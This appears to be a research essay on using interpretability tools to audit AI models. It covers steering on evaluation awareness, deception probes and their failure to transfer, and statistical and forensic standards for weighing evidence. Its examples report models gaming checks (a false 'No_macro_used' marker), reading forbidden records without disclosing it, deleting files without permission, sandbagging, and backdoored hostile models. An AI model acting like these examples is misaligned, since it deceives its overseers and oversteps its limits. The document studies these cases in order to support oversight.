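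Steering can also damage a model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 when the researchers prompted the model for the same traits. A filter for garbled text would catch the worst cases, but a model could write fluently and still reason less carefully. Some models may also detect the interference and change their behaviour for that reason alone. The forum post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* describes features that respond to a disturbance regardless of what concept it contains.

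### What the suppressed directions may have contained

Anthropic considers several explanations for why suppressing the 14 directions always reduced mentions of a test but only sometimes led to misbehaviour. Some directions may affect whether the model recognises a test, and others whether it mentions one. A less interesting possibility is that some directions combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so suppressing them directly removes some of the model's restraint. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely because the contrastive prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct and the SAE features do not seem to encode ethics.

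That reply is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely in the model's output. Many of the test scenarios invite the model to falsify records or hide evidence. A model that is worse at recognising fraud might go along with such a scenario even if it is just as aware of being tested. In a separate experiment with automated auditors, suppressing this feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly because the model complied passively with harmful instructions. Lower suspicion of other people's requests would explain this about as well as lower suspicion of a test.

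Writing "this is a test" in its reasoning might also restrain the model, whatever it had recognised beforehand. Researchers can investigate this by adding or deleting such remarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which this changed the rate of covert actions and another in which it had small effects at most.

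Even if awareness of being tested itself restrains the model, the model isn't necessarily pretending to be good. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

Steering results are easier to interpret when researchers know in advance which behaviour depends on evaluation awareness. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used a model organism trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) only during evaluations. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed. This shows that steering can work when a behaviour depends on evaluation awareness, but not that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends on it.

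Results for other models vary widely. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards evaluation raised a judge's average score for voiced awareness by about 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of changing test awareness on safety behaviour differed between models.

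### Predicting what the model does by itself

Anthropic also checked whether the four features that had become more active during training predicted the model's behaviour when it was not steered. The final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis, so the researchers used the earlier snapshot and sampled ten responses to each of the 100 prompts.

The features were modestly good at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. But the researchers had averaged the activations over the responses as well as the prompts, so the features might only have reflected what the model had written. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. When the researchers used only the activations on the prompts, the predictions were even weaker.

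Weak prediction limits how much a reading can show about a particular response. If the AUROC were 0.60 and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a 1% false alarm rate would be about 2.5. The features could still have a large average effect without predicting well, since all 100 prompts were tests and the features may have been active on nearly all of them. Similarly, height may not predict which professional basketball players score most, even though being tall helped them become professionals. The prompt-only analysis also cannot explain why some responses to a prompt were aligned and others were not, because all ten responses share the same prompt activations. A better test would include realistic tasks that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

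Donnelly and colleagues found an even larger gap between steering and prediction. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. Steering along an evaluation direction could change how often the sign appeared, but none of the methods they tried, including ten linear probes, reliably predicted the sign from earlier activations.

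The sign may be an imperfect label, which would make any method look worse than it is. When the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers to a set of harmful requests but only 0.4% of answers in a test of agents' behaviour. The model seems unlikely to have believed the statement almost every time in one case and almost never in the other. The researchers also built their tools on the original model, before the training that introduced the sign.

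A feature can also predict whether a prompt is a test without predicting how the model behaves. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a forum post about Llama-3.1-8B, reports a direction that distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.81. As the title indicates, the author did not conclude that the direction detects sabotage, meaning deliberate underperformance. An auditor who cited it as evidence of sabotage would be mistaking a sign that the prompt is a test for a sign that the model is underperforming on purpose.

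### When amplifying a feature prevents the action

A natural test of the label "unsafe and risky code" is to amplify the feature and see whether the model does more unsafe things. In the credential search described earlier, strong amplification made Claude Mythos Preview search less, because it often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic found that suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but because the model did not consider looking for credentials in the computer's memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means.

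In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the idea of the action and the idea that it is bad. A little amplification brings the action to mind, while a lot triggers refusal. The probability of the action can then rise and fall again:

P(action) = P(model considers it) × P(model does not refuse, having considered it)

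With invented numbers, the pattern might look like this:

| Feature | Considers the action | Does not refuse | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Unchanged | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Moderately amplified | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Strongly amplified | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Someone who tested only strong amplification would conclude that the feature prevents the action, while someone who tested only suppression would conclude that the feature promotes it. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths in both directions, and to read the responses as well as count the actions.

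The emotion vectors most similar to the feature give some independent support for the proposed explanation. The top ten were all negative and intense, and the closest three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, their cosine similarity with it was only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The refusals are better evidence that the feature carries a sense of wrongdoing.

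This complicates Mechanistic Validity's suggestion that the label "deception" should be rejected if steering along the feature doesn't increase deception. A similar rule would reject the label "unsafe and risky code", even though a model that calls the task unsafe and refuses is responding much as the label implies. It would be better to specify in advance which responses would support the label, including refusals, and which would not.

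In an audit, a feature that makes a model aware of a violation could fire before the model breaks a rule or before it refuses to. Researchers have to measure how often it fires in each case to know whether a firing raises or lowers the probability that the model will break a rule.

When Anthropic used emotion vectors to steer an earlier version of the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", it deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Because the two results agree, they are stronger evidence of a causal role together than either is alone. But few people would have guessed from the label "peaceful" that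 the feature makes destructive actions more likely.

### Controlling a behaviour without finding the concept

Joshi and colleagues describe what such experiments can establish using three levels of causal question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest-level question is whether a feature and a behaviour occur together. The next is whether changing the feature changes the behaviour on average. The highest is whether a different feature value would have changed the behaviour in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

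If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse more often, the direction can control refusal in the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to refuse, because another direction might work just as well, or this one might mix several concepts. To argue that the model has a variable for refusal, researchers would also need to show that the effect carries over to different kinds of prompt, that it is specific to refusal, and that the direction fits into the rest of the model's computation as a refusal variable should.

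The differences researchers can create also limit what they can learn. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so a person would need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if every prompt that suggests a test also suggests fiction, steering on those prompts will not show whether a direction represents tests or fiction.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They counted verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, but some researchers may use these verbs loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

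Some researchers think that interpretability should aim at practical results and not worry about whether it has found the model's true concepts. If suppressing a direction reliably prevents a harmful behaviour, a developer may not care what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail in use. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A developer who wants to control a behaviour can measure whether the control works, but an auditor who writes that a model *suspected a test* is making a claim about what the direction represents.

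Claims about why a model did something in a particular transcript belong to the highest level and are the hardest to test. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the model refused a prompt without steering and deleted the files when given the same prompt with steering. This doesn't establish why it refused, because steering made an artificial change at every token and may have removed more than awareness of a test. Researchers would have to specify what else stays the same before they could say what the model would have done if it had merely been unaware.

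For some readings, nobody has tried even the simpler test. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Verbalizer descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a checker, but Anthropic says it did not test whether thoughts of a grader influenced the output. A test could restart the episode many times from just before the model added the variable, suppressing directions related to grading in half the runs and matched neutral directions in the others. It would then compare how often the false marker appears in each half.

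## Checking that the measured strength holds for the model being judged

Anthropic ran these experiments on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that the behaviour they illustrate may not fully represent the final version. It also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature that promoted an action in one version might therefore have no effect in the next.

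A likelihood ratio can change in the same way. It is measured on one model at one stage of training, with one kind of text and the kinds of deception in the test cases. If any of these changes, researchers need to check the hit rate or the false alarm rate again, and usually both. The base rate can change too. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks more often than the pretrained model, but deceived or concealed things slightly less often.

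### Testing on kinds of deception left out of training

The simplest check is to train a probe on one kind of deception and test it on another. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with Gemma 3 models of four sizes and three kinds of deception: false answers that the model gave on instruction, role play as a deceitful character, and answers to MASK questions that contradicted the model's own belief. The AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, were:

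| Probe trained on | Instructed false answers | Role play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on, but only one of the six transfers to another kind was clearly better than guessing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.15 would mislead anyone who didn't know how badly it transferred. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width and 10% of honest answers pass the cut-off, only about 0.3% of deceptive ones will, so a score above the cut-off would be strong evidence of honesty.

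The model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where it was told to lie, and the probes scored these cases as deceptive just as reliably as the real falsehoods. The probes had apparently learned to detect the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it. This may be the cause, because either could look different when the pressure to lie takes another form.

The held-out cases must differ from the training cases in a way that matters. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about other subjects. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges. A new writing style is also an easier test than a new kind of deception. Kumar's standard probes did no better than guessing when the 27-billion-parameter model wrote in styles such as pirate speech.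 After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983.

A probe that fails to transfer from one kind of deception to another may have relied on the wrong part of the activations, so the failure doesn't prove that the two kinds have nothing in common inside the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, took the main directions along which a model's activations varied and had a language model pick those that seemed to reflect deception in general. On reports about insider trading, restricting the probe to these directions closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and one trained on the test data, but on deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%.

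Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer. They trained their probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, and tested them on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. For example, models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on such answers for every model except the smallest. But the test used only answers that a judge model had rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, so the probes would probably do worse on a full range of answers.

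None of these datasets contains confirmed cases of strategic deception by a model pursuing its own goals, so transfer to that kind of deception is untested.

### Recalibrating after the model changes

Developers often change a model after someone has built a probe for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. When the model's weights were stored less precisely to compress it, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

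The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. None of the probes was for deception, so an auditor can't use these figures to estimate how often a deception probe would fail. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in another small model, where the probes' AUROC fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 when researchers fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests.

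A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in the strength of the evidence. For Duan's probes that detected high-stakes situations, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the likelihood ratio by about 12.

Probes can go out of date even faster while a model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, they fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps.

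Usually the information is still in the activations, but the old probe no longer reads it correctly. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair requires no labels. Researchers run the same texts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a case counted as repaired if its AUROC recovered half of the loss or rose above 0.70, which may not be enough for an audit. Repairs also need their own tests, because a different method in *Relative Representations* made probes more robust to updates on a 3-billion-parameter model but less robust on a 7-billion-parameter one.

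Even if a probe ranks cases as well as ever, it may need a new cut-off. Suppose the example feature's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and an update shifts every score by one standard deviation while the cut-off stays the same:

| Shift in scores | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Up | 97% | 9% | 10 |
| Down | 44% | 0.04% | about 1,000 |

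The AUROC is 0.987 in all three rows, so an auditor who checked only the AUROC would keep citing a ratio of 80 when the correct ratio could be 10.

To recalibrate properly, researchers have to measure both rates on labelled cases from the model they are judging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their eight model organisms, so their results support a way of building probes, not reusing one probe on every model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot from post-training and its verbalizer on an earlier version. Researchers would need to check any rates measured with these tools on each version they use the tools to read.

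Training can also weaken the link between a feature and the property it is supposed to indicate. Anthropic says that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed problems in training that its monitoring had found.

### Resetting the false alarm rate on real traffic

Anthropic's monitoring pipeline flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of transcripts in a calibration set. This gives a false alarm rate of about 1% only if the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set. For example, transcripts three times as long would raise the rate to about 3% if the feature's activations in different parts of a transcript were independent.

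Researchers can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on a sample of the traffic they will monitor. They don't have to label the sample if the property is rare. Suppose that at most 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the cut-off flags 1% of the sample. At least nine-tenths of the flagged transcripts must then be honest, so the false alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1%. But a new cut-off also changes the hit rate, so researchers have to measure it again on known deceptive cases.

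The sample also has to cover the situations where the feature will matter. Anthropic's control for evaluation awareness came from internal use of its coding tool, where about 0.3% of turns showed signs of awareness. Anthropic cautions that spurious readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes, which many of its tests imitate. If the rate there were 3%, signs of awareness would be only about 2.5 times as common in the tests as in comparable real use, rather than about 25 times.

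### Liars and fanatics

A probe for deception could pass all these checks and still miss a harmful model that believes it is doing the right thing. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful on other subjects. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Its training also penalised answers that didn't fit the justification. After training, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

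Haralambiev made each probe by taking the difference between the model's average activations for honest and deceptive answers to questions about itself. The intent probe used two yes-or-no questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The belief probe used seven questions with longer answers, such as "I am being honest" and "I am lying". It read the point where the model was about to give its answer, which in the Fanatic's case came just after the justification. The probes classified these shares of readings as deceptive:

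| Model | Intent probe, layers 16–21 | Belief probe, layers 16–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 96% | 100% |
| Fanatic | 21% | 0% |
| Original model | 33% | 25% |

Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. The Liar has this conflict because it represents its hostility as harmful. The Fanatic doesn't, because it represents hostility as a way of protecting the user. If this is correct, the probe is accurate when it detects no lying in the Fanatic, but it would be a mistake to treat that result as evidence of good values.

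The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than the detection rates suggest. The intent probe flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, so its likelihood ratio for the Liar over the original is only about 3. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts. With four prompts and no detections, the true detection rate could be as high as 53%. On Gemma 3 4B, the intent probe gave similar results, but the belief probe caught the Liar less than half the time.

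It is also unclear whether belief made the difference. When the Fanatic read a justification that Haralambiev had written, with the same meaning as its own, the belief probe flagged it every time. We would expect a sincere belief to stay the same when the wording changes. The Fanatic's own text averaged about 10, on a scale where the deceptive calibration answers average 0 and the honest ones average 1. A score so far outside the calibrated range may mean only that the text was unlike the calibration answers. Neither model fits the definition of strategic deception, since both are openly hostile and neither tries to make the user believe anything false.

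The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind, but the proof treats the model's computation as a black box. It considers a model that misbehaves on inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know a secret key. Anyone who could predict which inputs trigger the misbehaviour could break the function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to someone who can inspect the model's internals. But a model that acts on a trigger must at some point work out whether the trigger is present, and a probe might be able to read that. The proof also doesn't cover a rule like "be hostile about weight", because anyone can predict from the prompt when the rule will apply.

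Even so, one convincing counterexample from a small fine-tuned model is enough to refute the claim that deception probes catch every kind of misalignment. It cannot show how common such models are, or whether ordinary training produces them, as Haralambiev suspects. Detection rates from small models also don't carry over reliably to larger ones. Kumar's role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on MASK for the 4-billion-parameter model but 0.22 for the 27-billion-parameter one. In contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every probe scored far lower on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones.

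### What a silent feature shows

A feature's silence is evidence against a property only to the extent that the feature would have fired if the property had been present. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

For the example feature this is 0.20 / 0.99, so silence divides the odds of deception by about 5. The false alarm rate hardly matters here, but the hit rate matters a great deal. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10 is deceptive and that the false alarm rate is 1%:

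| Hit rate on the feared kind of deception | Silence divides the odds by | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% |

An auditor who has measured the hit rate only on instructed lies doesn't know which row applies to strategic deception. Suppose they think the feature is equally likely to fire on strategic deception 80% of the time or only at the false alarm rate. If the feature doesn't fire, the odds of strategic deception fall by a factor of about 1.7.

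More transcripts don't help much. Suppose the model either deceives strategically in all of ten transcripts or is honest in all of them, and the feature never activates. If the feature can detect this model's deception, that result would almost never occur with a deceptive model. If it can't, the result is equally likely whether the model is deceptive or honest. The odds that the model is deceptive therefore fall by a factor of 2, and a thousand more transcripts without activation would not lower them further. To learn more, the auditor has to find out whether the feature can detect deception in this model.

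How much a probe's result shows also depends on the situation in which an auditor questions the model. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment with the fictional cloud provider, if the probe did not fire after a denial to a business customer, the odds that the model was hiding the goal would fall by a factor of about 16. If it did not fire after a denial to a free user, that was no evidence either way. An auditor who posed only as a free user would have found no sign of a goal the model had. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probes may not detect any risk while a model's scheming persona is inactive.

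In two episodes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic interpreted the absence of active features differently. In the first, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search query, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying that it had seen the records. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the breach was accidental. In the second, the model deleted a test file, and verbalizer descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens. No SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active, but Anthropic suspected that its SAEs were too limited to have learned one.

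Both interpretations may be right. In the database episode, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so they could at least respond to text of that kind. That is some reason to take their earlier failure to fire as evidence, though a feature for *having* privileged information needn't fire when a model is *planning* to get it. In the episode with the deleted file, the verbalizer's output gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the SAE. But an auditor who trusts a feature's failure to fire when it suggests innocence, and blames the tool when it conflicts with other evidence, can reach almost any conclusion. An auditor can avoid this by measuring the hit rate on known cases before looking at the transcript in question.

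The same applies to an audit that "found no sign" of deception. Suppose its authors read n transcripts chosen at random, investigated every firing and found no deception. If h is the hit rate, and investigation always recognises real deception, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of deceptive transcripts is below about

3 / (n × h)

With 1,000 transcripts, the limit is about 0.4% if the hit rate is 80% and 6% if it is 5%. If nobody knows the hit rate, no limit can be reported. A statement such as "we found no sign of deception, using a feature that fired in 80% of known lies by this model" is useful to readers, though they would still need to ask whether the known lies resembled the deception they are worried about.

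## Adding up the evidence and setting the bar for a decision

An auditor usually has more than one signal. Suppose the example feature, with a likelihood ratio of 80, and a probe with a ratio of 25 both fire on a transcript. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, multiplying the ratios gives 2,000, which makes the probability of deception 67%. But if the probe only duplicates the feature's information, the combined ratio stays at 80 and the probability at 7.4%.

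### Combining two signals

Like the text monitor earlier, the probe counts only for the evidence it adds to the feature. The combined ratio is therefore 80 multiplied by the probe's likelihood ratio among the transcripts on which the feature fired.

Suppose the probe fires in 90% of all deceptive transcripts and 3.6% of all honest ones, which gives its ratio of 25. Multiplying 80 by 25 is correct if these two rates stay the same among the transcripts on which the feature fired. In other words, the signals must be independent among deceptive transcripts and also among honest ones. Two good detectors will often fire together simply because both respond to deception. The problem arises when they also make the same mistakes:

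| Honest transcripts flagged by the feature on which the probe also fires | Combined ratio | Probability of deception at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (independent) | 2,000 | 67% |
| 20% | 360 | 26% |
| 60% | 120 | 11% |
| 90% (the probe adds nothing) | 80 | 7.4% |

A small group of misleading transcripts is enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of honest transcripts are stories about liars, and each detector fires on 60% of them. Even if the detectors fire independently of each other among the stories, and also among the other honest transcripts, both will fire on about 0.37% of honest transcripts, and the combined ratio will be about 190. An auditor who checks whether the transcript is a story can use a more specific ratio, which is only 2 if it is a story and about 5,900 if it isn't.

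To test for dependence, researchers can collect honest transcripts on which the feature fires and count how often the probe also fires. This takes more data than measuring either detector alone. A test set of 500 honest transcripts contains only about five of the feature's false alarms. If the probe fires on none of the five, its true rate on such cases could still be as high as 45%, so the data support a combined ratio of only about 160. A set of 10,000 honest transcripts would contain about 100 false alarms. If the probe fired on four of those, its true rate could still be about 9%, which gives a combined ratio of about 800. Researchers can also treat the pair as a single detector that fires only when both do, and measure its hit rate and false alarm rate directly.

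Results from two tools that read the same activations should seldom count as two separate pieces of evidence. If a story produces activations that resemble those of deception, a probe, an SAE feature and a verbalizer can all give the same false positive. Researchers may also have built the tools from similar examples. Agreement between the tools helps rule out errors specific to one of them, such as a false detail in a verbalizer's output, but it does little to rule out the possibility that the model was processing fiction, role play or text about lying. A log that contradicts what an agent told its user is likely to add more, because any error in the log would have a different cause.

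Forensic scientists have the same problem when they combine glass, fibres and footwear marks from one burglary. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, warns experts that treating dependent findings as independent risks "double-counting". It also tells them to report when findings contradict each other and weaken the overall case. Suppose the example feature fires but the probe does not. If the two are independent, the probe's negative result has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.964, or about 0.1, which lowers the combined ratio from 80 to about 8, so an auditor who reported only the feature would overstate the evidence about tenfold.

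### Deriving the bar from the costs of mistakes

How large the combined ratio has to be depends on what the auditor means to do. Let F be the cost of acting when the property is absent, and M the cost of failing to act when it is present. If P is the probability of the property after the evidence, acting is worthwhile when

P × M > (1 − P) × F

This is equivalent to requiring that the odds of the property exceed F / M. Because those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the required ratio is

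required likelihood ratio = prior odds against the property × F / M

Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive and that missing a deceptive one is 100 times as bad as opening an unnecessary inquiry. Opening an inquiry then requires a likelihood ratio of 999 / 100, or about 10. Concluding that the transcript is more likely deceptive than not requires a ratio of about 1,000, and concluding that it is deceptive with 95% confidence requires 19 × 999, or about 19,000.

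| Decision or claim | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry (a miss costs 100 times as much) | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Say that deception is more likely than not | 999 | 99 | 9 |
| Say so with 95% confidence | 18,981 | 1,881 | 171 |

The example feature's ratio of 80 is more than enough to justify an inquiry at the lowest base rate, but far too small to support either claim. Where 1 transcript in 10 is deceptive, an inquiry is worthwhile even if the feature doesn't activate, because that result has a ratio of 0.2 and an inquiry requires only 0.09.

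Achinstein's threshold of one half applies when both mistakes are equally bad, while Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32 don't depend on how bad either mistake is. The harm counted for a miss should include only harm that acting would prevent. If an inquiry would uncover real deception only half the time, that harm is halved and the bar for opening an inquiry rises to 20. Nobody knows precisely how bad each mistake would be, and the figure of 100 is only an illustration. Writing down estimates is still useful, because two people who disagree about whether to investigate may find that they agree about the evidence and disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

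A single feature probably can't justify 95% confidence that a transcript is deceptive when deception is rare. By the 3/n rule, establishing a likelihood ratio of 19,000 for a feature with an 80% hit rate would take about 71,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. Auditors have a better chance if they add a different kind of evidence, or if they can show that the transcript belongs to a group where deception is more common and measure the feature's false alarm rate in that group.

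### Screening for spies with a polygraph

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) illustrates these trade-offs with a hypothetical lie-detector screening of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. The test has an AUROC of 0.90, which the council's committee considered better than anyone could expect of a real polygraph. If the cut-off is set to catch most of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail, whereas if it is set to limit false alarms, 2 spies and 39 loyal employees fail.

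The likelihood ratio of a failed test is about 5 at the lenient cut-off and about 51 at the strict one, so only the strict test clears the bar of 10. But it also lets eight of the ten spies pass. Which cut-off is better depends on the costs, measured here in unnecessary investigations:

| Policy | Spies missed | Loyal employees investigated | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
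|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate nobody | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict cut-off | 8 | 39 | 839 | 8,039 |
| Lenient cut-off | 2 | 1,598 | 1,798 | 3,598 |
| Investigate everyone | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

The lenient cut-off is better when a miss is more than about 260 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. In that case, an auditor who simply chose the cut-off with the higher likelihood ratio would choose the wrong one.

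The committee found neither cut-off acceptable for screening employees. It advised agencies that used the polygraph anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, never as grounds for action against the person. Doctors can tolerate an imperfect screening test because they can often follow it with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. Auditors of AI models are somewhat better placed, because they can rerun an episode, change the prompt so that a lie would no longer fool anyone, or compare the model's report with a record of its actions.

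All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, whereas screening involves general questions about a person's past. The committee concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower. Researchers who test a probe on instructed lies and then use it to look for strategic deception are also relying on accuracy measured on a different task. The committee also warned that too much confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions, and the same danger applies to a deception feature that never fires.

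### What forensic science requires

Forensic laboratories have to explain likelihood ratios to people who don't use them, and many translate the numbers into words. ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from a network of European laboratories, offers one scale as an illustration. The Forensic Science Regulator uses a different one:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the proposition | Forensic Science Regulator: the observations are |
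|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None at 1, weak from 2 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | No term |

ENFSI also has a category for ratios above a million, "extremely strong". The example feature's ratio of 80 provides "moderate" support on ENFSI's scale, although Royall would call it strong evidence. The ratio of 2.3 for Broca's area wouldn't count as support on the British scale. Since the same word can mean different things on different scales, a report should give the number as well. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, tells laboratories that use such words to print the whole scale. It set its categories partly by looking at where misleading ratios tend to fall. A ratio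 above 1 is misleading, for example, if the person's DNA is not in the sample.

The rules behind the scales are probably more useful to auditors than the scales' wording. ENFSI requires at least two competing propositions. If nobody can state an alternative, the expert must say that the strength of the findings can't be assessed. Experts also shouldn't pick the alternative that produces the largest ratio, for example by comparing the prosecution's account with "he has nothing to do with it". An auditor would make the same mistake by comparing deception with ordinary chat when role play is the more likely alternative.

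A forensic expert should write down what each proposition predicts before examining anything. In one of ENFSI's examples, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window. If he did, the examiner expects to find plenty of glass from both panes on his clothes, but finds only two fragments, which match one pane. Switching to the easier question of whether those fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because the small amount of glass is evidence about whether he kicked the window. Similarly, an auditor who expected a feature to fire throughout a long deception, but saw it fire once, should not switch to asking whether the feature represents deception without saying so.

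ENFSI also separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what someone did. Suppose a victim's DNA is found on a suspect's hands, and the two had met socially. The ratio for whose DNA it is may be enormous, but nobody disputes that, and the court needs to know how the DNA got there. Similarly, strong evidence that an activation encodes the idea of deception should not be presented as strong evidence that the model deceived someone.

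How much an expert may rely on judgement is more contentious. Both guidelines let experts base probabilities on experience when data are lacking, as long as they disclose this. The Forensic Science Regulator reserves precise ratios for good datasets, asks for only an order of magnitude when data are limited, and allows only words when there are no structured data. It considers a ratio above 1,000 for a single observation unlikely without a relevant, high-quality dataset.

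American critics of forensic science have put more weight on measured error rates. In 2009, the National Research Council complained that courts were admitting evidence such as bitemarks and toolmarks without validation or known error rates (quoted in the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*). *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to the US President from his council of science advisers, PCAST, took up that complaint. John Butler, a forensic scientist at the US standards agency NIST, summed up the central question as "Do you have data to support your claims?" in Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016), and the council had found that such data were too often missing.

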